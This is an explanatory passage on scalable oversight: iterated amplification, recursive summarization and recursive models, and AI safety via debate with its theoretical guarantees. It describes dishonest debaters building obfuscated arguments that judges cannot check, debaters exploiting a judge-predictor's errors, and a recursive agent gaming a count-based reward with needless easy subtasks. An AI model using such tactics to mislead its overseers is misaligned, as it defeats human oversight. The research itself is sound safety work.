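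| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is t from s in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The experiments compared iterated amplification with a model that learned from tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification had no correct answers to learn from except the lookups, but it solved the same tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training pair took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and Ĥ, which took about as much computation as training X on that pair.

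X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. At each level of difficulty, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. On these puzzles, the losses in accuracy stayed small enough for training to succeed.

In the shortest-path task, H looks for the first point on the path from x to y by asking X exactly the same question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever valid suggestion is closer to y according to X. The chain of questions has no natural end, so the definition doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but training from a random start still reached a good one. H could check whether two points were neighbours, which ruled out many bad answers at once, whereas a person who asks a copy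 "is this transit plan sound?" has no comparable test.

### What the loop needs

The question distribution D has to cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. Suppose the researchers had trained X only on powers from 32 to 63. H would then have asked X about powers from 16 to 31, which it had never been trained on. Unless X generalised to these lower powers, its subanswers would have stayed random, and so would the final answers, however long the training lasted.

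The researchers avoided this by giving equal shares of the questions to powers 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. If they had drawn powers at random from 2 to 63, only 3% of the questions would have been about powers 2 and 3, on which all the others depend. With real tasks, nobody can list the subquestions in advance, because they depend on what H decides to ask and on how X answered the previous one. Christiano and colleagues left the system's designer to construct a suitable D.

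Amplification also has to improve on X, if only slightly. If H gets no benefit from the copies, X has nothing new to learn. If H combines good subanswers badly, X will learn to give worse answers. The copies can work one after another if the task doesn't allow them to work in parallel.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a very similar loop, in which a search improves on the network's choice of move and the network learns to copy the search. But in Go the rules determine who won, so a program whose search made its moves worse would soon lose games. Iterated amplification has no such score. A "good" answer is whatever H's way of splitting questions and combining answers produces, so a decline in quality might be mistaken for progress.

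Distillation has to preserve most of the improvement. Suppose help from the copies raises the share of good answers from 60% to 66%, but after training on the better answers, X still gives good answers only 60% of the time. The next round then starts where the last one did. This can happen because X is too small, has too few examples, or cannot do in one step the work that the amplified system's skill depends on. X might also match the answers in training while acquiring goals that lead it to behave differently elsewhere.

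Even when all this goes well, X copies the tree of predicted human answers rather than the ideal tree, HCH. Perfect distillation gives X = Ĥ[X], whereas HCH satisfies HCH = H[HCH].

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes that a loop that trains by imitation leads to HCH only if it produces a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which takes infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. He adds that a separate human predictor is optional, since the model can take H's place for a fixed fraction of the questions, or do so more often when it is confident.

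A loop that trains X to win H's approval generally leads to a different tree from HCH, even in the limit. Every participant in HCH is a person, whereas in the approval version people alternate with models, and each model tries to maximise the approval of a person who is consulting an older model. Hubinger thinks such a tree could do better or worse than HCH, for the same reasons that a reward maximiser's report can be better or worse than anything the person would write. He also thinks it is difficult to guarantee anything about the tree, because that requires predicting how many approval-seeking models will behave. HCH might still be recoverable if H based approval on how close the model's answer was to what H would have said before seeing it, but that gives up the main attraction of training by reward.

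### Summarising novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried the approach with real people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained.

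People wrote summaries of single passages, or of groups of summaries, and the model learned to imitate them. Later, people compared pairs of the model's summaries. A reward model learned to predict which summary they would prefer, and the summarising model was trained to score well with the reward model. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took.

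Wu and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. A program divides the book, so there is no need to predict how a person would divide it. The model trained by imitation predicts what a person would write at each point in the tree, as in HCHᴾ. The model trained by reward relies on a prediction of what a person would prefer, which makes it closer to max-HCHᴬ. Training by reward worked better. On single passages, 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons gave a better model than 20,000 written summaries, and people produced comparisons about three times as fast as summaries.

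For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Over 15% received a 5. On average the model did significantly worse than people, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

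Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The surrounding chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labellers higher up the tree judged each summary only against the summaries below it, so such a mistake could be carried into higher-level summaries as fact. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the original text when the summaries looked confusing, but the models could not read enough text to do the same. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists lost context as one way decomposition fails, and describes which tasks can be usefully split as an open question.

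Scores for whole books were also lower than for any individual task, because errors accumulated up the tree. As in the 2018 loop, each improved model changed the inputs to the tasks above it, and more training on single passages generally improved the summaries one level up. But training on the whole tree worked no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor.

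Wu and colleagues suggest that poor summaries lower in the tree may have made the human feedback worse, since labellers agreed with each other less when the inputs were incoherent. They had no good explanation for the late decline and could not rule out a bug. If their suggestion is right, the substitution can also degrade H's own judgements, because people judge less well when they work from a faulty model's output.

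The project did not distill the process into a model that summarizes a book in one step, because that model would have had to read the whole book at once. Most of the computation went into the individual passages, so a one-step model would have saved little.

### Models that call themselves

More recent work keeps the recursion but no longer relies on a person. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a reasoning model to split complex tasks into pieces that a human-level AI can solve, because people find it hard to do this at scale.

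In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model split its own input. A program stores the input text as a variable and gives the model the text's length. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a language model on each. The variable works like the pointers in Ought's taxonomy, since the model can pass on a text it has never read in full.

In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answered the calls. On a benchmark that requires sorting and counting the entries in a long list, the score rose from 44 for GPT-5 alone to 56 with one level of calls and 58 with three. On a version that requires comparing entries in pairs, the same three setups scored 0.1, 58 and 76. Extra depth did not always help. On questions about large collections of code, the score fell from 66 with two levels to 58 with three.

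This does not involve a predictor of a human, because GPT-5 learned from a great deal of human writing but nobody trained it to reproduce a particular person's subquestions or judgements. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a much larger model working recursively, which improved the small model's results by a median of 28%. The small model learned to imitate the larger one, as Ĥ imitates H.

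*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of system. When the model writes a call, it pauses and a new copy starts with only the text of the question. The model resumes when the copy returns an answer. If the calls never end, the output is undefined, which is the problem Kennaway raised about HCH.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, went further and trained one model at every point in the tree. Each copy receives a reward for its own task and can receive a bonus for the tasks it hands on:

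reward = own success + λ × (average success of its subtasks)

Success is a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Because the model trains on every subtask that its copies create, the training distribution automatically covers the subquestions and changes along with the model. Christiano and colleagues had left it to the designer to ensure this coverage.

One test was a crafting game in which making an item requires first making its ingredients. Gandhi and colleagues trained models on medium-sized recipes and tested them on large ones. The recursive model solved 88% of the large recipes, against 20% for a single model with ample room for the whole task. On 50 research questions that required searching the web, recursion raised the success rate from 24% to 40%, though it took 18 times as long on the questions that both methods solved.

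When Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of successful subtasks instead of the average, the model created many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate on the actual tasks collapsed. An H who wants the right answer has no reason to do this, but a learned replacement will if the reward allows it.

A program could check every subtask in the crafting game. No such check existed for web research and long documents, so GPT-5-mini judged whether those subtasks had succeeded. This judge does part of what H would do, but it follows a written prompt and was not trained to predict any person's verdicts. Gandhi and colleagues still measured the accuracy of the final answers against the benchmarks' answer keys.

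Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, propose that recursion copes with larger tasks because every call can look familiar even when the task as a whole is new. They trained models on short tasks and tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, a model was trained to find two items in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, then tested on finding eight in texts of 2 to 4 million tokens. Scores on the long tasks closely followed training scores for the recursive system, but not for the plain model. On the list-counting benchmark, individual calls were about as accurate in the long tasks as in the short ones.

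This is encouraging for the condition on D because it suggests that training has to cover the kinds of call that occur but can leave out the largest questions. But it doesn't apply to every way of splitting. A rival system learned to read fixed portions of the text or write out long lists, which worked on short inputs but failed on long ones.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on easier, artificial tasks with fake tools and subanswers. The model did 26.9% better on average across eight hard benchmarks while using about half as many tokens. In the 2018 work, Ĥ had to learn from X's real subanswers because H's decisions depended on them. Fake subanswers can replace real ones only if they resemble those the model will receive in use. Zhang and colleagues' training also uses no human predictor.

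*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a single model to split tasks, solve them, and also evaluate the results with rubrics it writes itself. Training favours rubrics that rank attempts in the same order as verified outcomes do, so the method depends on having verified outcomes to train on.

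## Debate: following one disputed path through the tree

Debate avoids building the whole consultation tree by visiting only one path, whereas iterated amplification does so by training a model to answer in one step. In debate, one model gives an answer along with the subanswers it depends on, a second model picks the subanswer it disputes, and they argue about that one in the same way. The judge rules only on the last and smallest claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei found the method while trying to understand amplification better, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

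### The game

Two debaters, usually copies of the same model, each state an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One debater wins exactly when the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so two debaters could earn the reward by telling consistent lies.

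"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. The first debater proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins. Nobody has mentioned beaches, flights or the weather in Alaska. If one of those were a better objection to Bali, a strong opponent would have used it, so the short exchange is evidence about all the arguments it leaves out.

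This inference depends on the opponent's skill. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said that a transcript should not necessarily convince the judge by itself. It supports the winning answer only if the unchallenged claims were correct.

The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards, a developer can use a debater's opening answer without running the rest of the debate, so the trained debater plays the same role as the distilled model in amplification. Training is meant to make this opening answer honest, which requires that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". According to Irving and colleagues, experiments have to test this claim for each kind of question.

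### Counting primes along one path

The prime-counting question shows how much of the tree a debate can skip. N(s) again counts the primes that begin with the binary digits s, and for 4-bit numbers N(1) is 2. Suppose the first debater, Alice, claims that N(1) = 3. At each step she must say how her count divides between the two strings that are one digit longer, and her opponent, Bob, picks the part he disputes.

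| Disputed claim | Alice's subanswers | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| N(1) = 3 | N(10) = 1 and N(11) = 2 | N(11) = 2 |
| N(11) = 2 | N(110) = 1 and N(111) = 1 | N(111) = 1 |
| N(111) = 1 | N(1110) = 0 and N(1111) = 1 | N(1111) = 1 |

The last claim is true only if 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the false count in a different subanswer, but her subanswers have to add up to the count above them, so whenever that count is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. If she had said N(1) = 2 and divided it correctly, every claim Bob could dispute would have been true.

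The ideal tree needs 15 people for this question. In the debate, one judge checks three additions and tests one number. For 100-bit primes, the tree needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ people, while the judge checks 99 additions and tests one number.

Debate reduces the judge's work but not the debaters', and it assumes that the debaters can do theirs. Alice has to know the correct counts, and Bob has to know which of hers are wrong. According to Irving and colleagues, the best known method of counting the primes up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits.

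### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm J that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question. J outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. The problems that J can settle depend on how many statements it hears:

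J(q) — no statements: the class P

∃x J(q, x) — one statement: NP

∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) — two statements: Σ₂P

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … J(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) — polynomially many statements: PSPACE

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". On the third line, Alice wins if there exists a statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another quantifier, and the two kinds alternate because the debaters take turns. Irving and colleagues compare the first line to supervised learning, in which people supply the answers, and the second to reinforcement learning, in which people only have to recognise a good answer.

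PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so it can run for up to 2ᵐ steps without repeating a state. No polynomial-time judge could follow such a computation from start to finish.

A debate can still settle the computation's result. Alice states what the memory contains at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. If her final state is wrong, at least one half of the run must contain a mistake, and Bob says which half. Alice then states the contents in the middle of that half, and so on. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In terms of quantifiers, there exists a middle state such that, for every choice of half, Alice can defend that half. This proves the theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time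 judge with whom optimal play gives the correct answer. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best possible move. Training might not come close to such play. For instance, Irving and colleagues worry that two debaters who have learned to be honest could forget how to point out lies, and one could then win for a while by lying again.

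The theorem also assumes a judge that never makes a mistake. People have weaknesses that debaters can exploit, such as a tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, as an intuition rather than a finding, that debate may improve the answers of judges above a certain level of ability and amplify the errors of judges below it.

Halving the run works only if each step has one correct result, but H may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose H answers "no" to a certain kind of question with probability 0.1, and a computation asks ten such questions independently. Alice could claim that H said "no" all ten times. The probability of this is one in ten billion, but Bob cannot point to a false step because each answer is plausible by itself. Irving and colleagues identified this problem for simulations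 with random steps and left it unsolved.

### A model in the judge's chair

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can give. If a judge needs ten minutes per debate, judging a million debates would take one person about 83 working years. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed that people judge some of the debates and that a model trained on their verdicts judge the rest. This model is a human predictor Ĥ with a narrower task than in amplification. It takes a finished debate as input and outputs the probability that H would rule for each side.

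They expected this predictor to need less skill and less training data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers can also test the predictor by showing the same debates to it and to people, but no such test exists for a large predicted tree. Barnes similarly told Filan that imitating people's verdicts on short pieces of argument is easier than solving the original problem. She agreed that the predictor would need new human verdicts as the debates improved.

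Comparing Ĥ's verdicts with people's on the same debates measures only their average agreement on that sample. The debaters are rewarded for finding statements that win, which may include statements that win Ĥ's verdict but would not win H's. A predictor that matches people well at the start of training may therefore match them badly on the debates that training produces.

### The digit experiment of 2018

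Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of an image. It had learned to recognise digits from bright pixels chosen at random, and with six of them it named the right digit 59.4% of the time.

Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose pixels that made the digit look like a different one. A search program chose the pixels for both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move and using the judge to evaluate the outcomes.

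| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns give the share of debates that the honest side won. In the first version of the debate, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The judge faced the same test alone, so the rise from 59.4% to 74.4% comes from having an honest debater choose half the pixels, even though a liar chose the other half. In the second version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel, and the judge only compared the two claims. The honest side could then choose pixels that ruled out that digit. To make this harder for the honest side, the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

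The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because the search had found the mistakes that were easiest to cause. The judge's overall accuracy did not reveal this pattern. Irving and colleagues attribute it partly to the rules, which let debaters reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could otherwise have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have ink. The experts in Ought's film-review experiment were similarly limited, since they could reply only with quotations.

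In this experiment a learned model acted as judge from the start, but it was trained to recognise digits from correct labels, not to predict human verdicts. The results show that honest debaters can beat liars before a weak judge. They don't measure how well a model can learn a person's verdicts.

### Who answers, and for what reward

In amplification, H or the human predictor splits questions and combines answers, and the model X answers the subquestions. If X learns by imitation, nothing rewards it for making a false answer persuasive. In debate, the debaters do all the splitting and answering, and the human predictor only has to deliver the verdict. Each debater can gain by giving a false subanswer that the judge will accept, and by exposing the other's false subanswers.

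In a debate, nobody has to predict which subquestions a person would ask, and a debater can dispute a claim for a reason that no person would have thought of. A debate can also need far fewer statements than the tree has levels. If a person can compare two holiday destinations at a time, a tree that chooses among 1,024 of them needs ten levels of comparisons. A debate needs two statements. The first debater names a destination, and the second names a better one if there is one. Debate experiments are also easier to arrange. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, while a debate about the same tree takes two debaters and a judge.

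The drawback of debate is that it rewards the debaters for taking a path where the human predictor, Ĥ, makes mistakes, although its mistakes elsewhere in the tree don't matter. Amplification needs Ĥ to do well at every point in the tree, but nobody is looking for the questions on which it does badly. Irving and colleagues think small changes could bring the two methods closer together, such as training the model that asks the questions in amplification to expose inconsistencies in X's answers rather than to copy a person's subquestions. In theory the two methods have similar power, because polynomial-length games and polynomial-depth recursion both define PSPACE.

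### What happened with human debaters

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* experiments from the second half of 2019 in which people served as both debaters and judges. The debaters understood physics well, unlike the judges. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

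When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one often avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand them or diverted attention. Even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The researchers therefore required the debaters to state separate claims and then argue about one of them.

This made ambiguous wording more useful to the dishonest side. In a small example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, of which there are four, and then to a claim that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but 5 has already been counted among the primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, only 7 qualifies and the claim is false. The dishonest debater would like to include 5 when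 defending the claim and exclude it when defending the addition.

Barnes and colleagues address this by saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question the copy later. The copy does not know which claim is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. Developers can do this with a model, but with human debaters the researchers had to approximate it, for example by going back and replaying part of the debate. In theory, this "cross-examination" extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. The researchers also found it helpful in several practical examples.

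### Obfuscated arguments

The next problem had no such remedy. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters knew was flawed even though neither could find the flaw. The rules depended on debaters being able to locate any flaw they knew existed, and a debater who could not do so lost the debate.

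Barnes and Christiano show with a little logic how to spread one flaw over many steps. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a claim F that both debaters know to be false. They choose some statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false, and offer two subclaims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these subclaims imply F, which is false, so one of them must be false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The honest debater therefore knows that exactly one subclaim is wrong, but can only guess which.

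The dishonest debater can then split each subclaim in the same way. To defend A, they choose another uncertain statement B and claim that B implies A, and that if B implies A then A is true. They defend the second subclaim the same way, using a statement C. There are now four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a ¼ probability of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subclaims, with still only one of them false. Whichever path the debate follows, the honest debater can truthfully say only that the final step has about a 99.9% chance of being correct. A judge who checks one step has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 512 different steps for an even chance.

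In the prime-counting debate, Bob had unlimited computing power, as the theorem assumes, so he always knew which count was wrong. Here he has only as much computing power as his opponent, and nobody knows which path leads to the mistake.

If judges distrusted every long argument whose steps nobody could fully vouch for, a dishonest debater could defeat a correct argument of 1,024 steps by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about the physics questions could also be long. One tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. To rule for the honest side on some of the final claims, judges would have needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

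An expert can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the false step, because experts often recognise answers through concepts and habits learned from many earlier problems. An argument that a layperson can follow has to do without these, so its steps may be unfamiliar to the expert too. For example, a physicist may see at once that energy conservation rules out an answer but have no quick way to find the mistake in a long argument about individual forces. Explaining why the argument looks suspicious might not help either if the reason is that such problems usually work out more simply.

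If an argument is short enough, the debaters can write it out in full and have a human predictor check every step. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version whose steps people can judge may be far too long for a model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning was short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the results of a debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, a class like NP except that the proof checker may use random choices. Debate then loses most of its apparent advantage over checking a single written argument.

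Amplification has an equivalent problem. In a comment on the post, Barnes explained that it arises when a split includes questions the model cannot answer. A tree with a bad split and a wrong answer may look the same as one with a good split and the right answer, unless somebody unpacks the whole tree.

The evidence from people is suggestive but limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had reviewed a number of these arguments and believed that anyone could become good at making them with practice, but had not firmly established this by experiment. The team had also not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether those experts could find the flaws. The logical construction does not depend on those experiments, but it needs statements that neither debater can settle, and it is still unclear how often real questions provide them.

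Prover–estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), partly solves the problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the protocol covers only problems that split in a sufficiently stable way.

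## What debate guarantees when human judgement is noisy

The 2018 theorem about debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake. Later work limits honest debaters to a realistic amount of computing power and allows human answers to vary from one occasion to the next. Its guarantees are weaker and depend on conditions that determine how well a predictor has to imitate a person.

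### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers questions in a single step. A machine M follows fixed instructions, and at some steps it sends a yes-or-no question to the oracle O and uses the reply to continue. Each reply is random and independent of the others, even when M repeats a question. The correct answer to a problem x is "yes" if M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3. The theory doesn't cover problems for which the probability is in between.

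In practice, M is a plan written in ordinary language. One of the paper's examples reviews the research on whether caffeine improves students' learning. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so M queries the oracle.

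For yes-or-no questions, this oracle is the same as the function H. A consultation tree with a depth limit is also a machine of this kind, once its longer answers are coded as yes-or-no answers. The assumption that repeated answers are independent fits real people badly, because somebody who hears the same question a hundred times will remember their first reply. The caffeine example therefore sends a disputed question to a group of raters, so H represents the group instead of one person.

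This model does not count randomness in human judgement as error. If three in four raters would call a study flawed, then 3/4 is the correct probability, and the theory cannot describe a mistake that all the raters share. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models the human as someone who checks parts of an argument and may check them wrongly. Its guarantees also require knowing, for each kind of task, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a reviewer gets each check right 98% of the time, a true claim has only about an 82% chance of passing ten checks.

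### Doubly-efficient debate

The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to follow the plan, and the judge needs far less. Alice claims that M outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this.

If H always gave the same reply to the same question, the debate could be very short. Alice would write out the whole run of M, Bob would point to one incorrect step, and the judge would check that step with at most one question to a person. Random replies bring back the problem that Irving and colleagues left unsolved, because no single reply is provably false. The new protocol makes Alice state probabilities and leaves the replies to chance. At each step t:

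1. Alice states p̂ₜ, the probability that the next reply is "yes", given the record so far.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives zₜ.
3. The reply goes on record as "yes" if zₜ ≤ p̂ₜ, and as "no" otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it, which he should do if p̂ₜ is wrong.

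Suppose Alice states 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.85. They add up to 1.47, so zₜ is 0.47 and the recorded reply is "yes". As long as one of the numbers is truly random, zₜ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a dishonest debater cannot steer the reply.

If Bob never aborts, the last entry on the record decides the debate. If he aborts at step t, the judge puts that question to people many times and compares the share of "yes" replies with p̂ₜ. Alice loses if the two differ by at least a set tolerance, and otherwise Bob loses. In the caffeine review, Alice might state that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob aborts there, people judge only that study.

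The debaters consult the oracle too, but they do so by predicting what people would say. Only the judge asks real people, so the cost in human time depends only on the judge's questions. After training, developers keep running the debate without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob aborts. (In the 2018 proposal, they could use the opening answer without a debate.)

### The Lipschitz condition and its price

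The judge can only measure a probability approximately, so Alice can get away with small misstatements. If she makes one at every step, they may add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other oracle O′

|P(M with O outputs 1) − P(M with O′ outputs 1)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′)

The difference between the oracles on a question is the gap between their probabilities of answering "yes", and the right-hand side takes the largest gap over all questions. Suppose M picks one of ten studies at random and repeats a person's verdict on it. If the probability of approval falls by 0.01 for every study, the probability that M outputs 1 also falls by 0.01, and K is 1. Suppose instead that M outputs 1 only if a person approves all ten studies. If the probability of approval falls from 0.99 to 0.98 for each study,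 the probability that all ten are approved falls from 0.904 to 0.817, which is almost nine times the drop for a single study. K is then about 10. For a machine with T steps, K is at most proportional to T.

The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up. The judge's tolerance is 1/(4d), and the judge collects 192 d² ln 100 replies to the disputed question:

| K | d | Tolerance | Human replies to one disputed question |
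|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 19.9 million |
| 2 | 300 | 1/1,200 | 79.6 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 | 2.0 billion |

This choice of d limits the effect of small misstatements. If all of Alice's misstatements are below 1/d, she is in effect running M with a slightly different oracle, and by the Lipschitz condition this changes the output's probability by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. If she makes a larger misstatement, Bob will very probably notice it from his own estimate and abort, and the judge will very probably confirm it.

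The theorem guarantees that when the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. When the correct answer is "no", an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5, whatever she does. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and repeating the debate widens the gap between the two probabilities.

The number of human replies depends on K but not on the length of the computation, so the paper calls it constant for a fixed K, but it is very large. At five minutes per reply, 19.9 million replies would take one person more than 800 working years. The proof's constants are loose, and Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would reduce the figure for K = 1 to about 3.3 million. But measuring a probability near one half to within 1/600 takes hundreds of thousands of replies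 under any analysis. The number also grows with K², so the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the number of replies grows than about how many a training run would need.

### Putting a predictor in the oracle's place

With numbers like these, developers would want Ĥ to answer in place of people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may overestimate how well debaters can predict human judgement, and that the judge's oracle is also likely to be flawed in practice. They leave both problems open. Their definitions still settle part of the matter, although they don't state the following result, which is inferred from those definitions.

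Suppose first that the debaters and the judge all use Ĥ. The theorem then applies with Ĥ as the oracle, provided M meets the Lipschitz condition there too. What it guarantees is the answer of the predicted computation. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between Ĥ and H on any question. By the Lipschitz condition at H, the two computations' probabilities of outputting 1 differ by less than Kε. The verdict therefore carries over to the ideal computation if

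P(M with H outputs 1) ≥ 2/3 + Kε

or, for a "no", if the probability is at most 1/3 − Kε. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ideal computation has to output 1 with probability at least 0.767, which excludes only the closer cases. With K = 10 and the same predictor, Kε is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

The weak point is that ε is the largest error on any question, whereas training controls the average error. In one version of the protocol, Alice also proposes the plan, which gives her another way to steer the debate towards Ĥ's mistakes. Bob cannot expose these mistakes because he and the judge rely on the same predictor.

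Debate tolerates much less prediction error when the judge asks real people and only the debaters use Ĥ, even though this setup looks safer. With K = 1 the tolerance is 1/600, so a prediction that is off by 0.1 has sixty times the permitted error. An honest Alice who states that prediction loses if Bob aborts there, and an honest Bob with the same mistaken prediction won't notice when a dishonest Alice exploits it. These losses give the debaters new information about people, which they can learn from during training.

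### Prover–estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. For a large software change, she would have to supply documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism. Prover–estimator debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, again follows a single path through the argument, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the flaw.

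An example with prime numbers illustrates the original problem. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is itself prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smallest prime factor into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it does not contain the factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but not which.

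The new protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states his probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice declares whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
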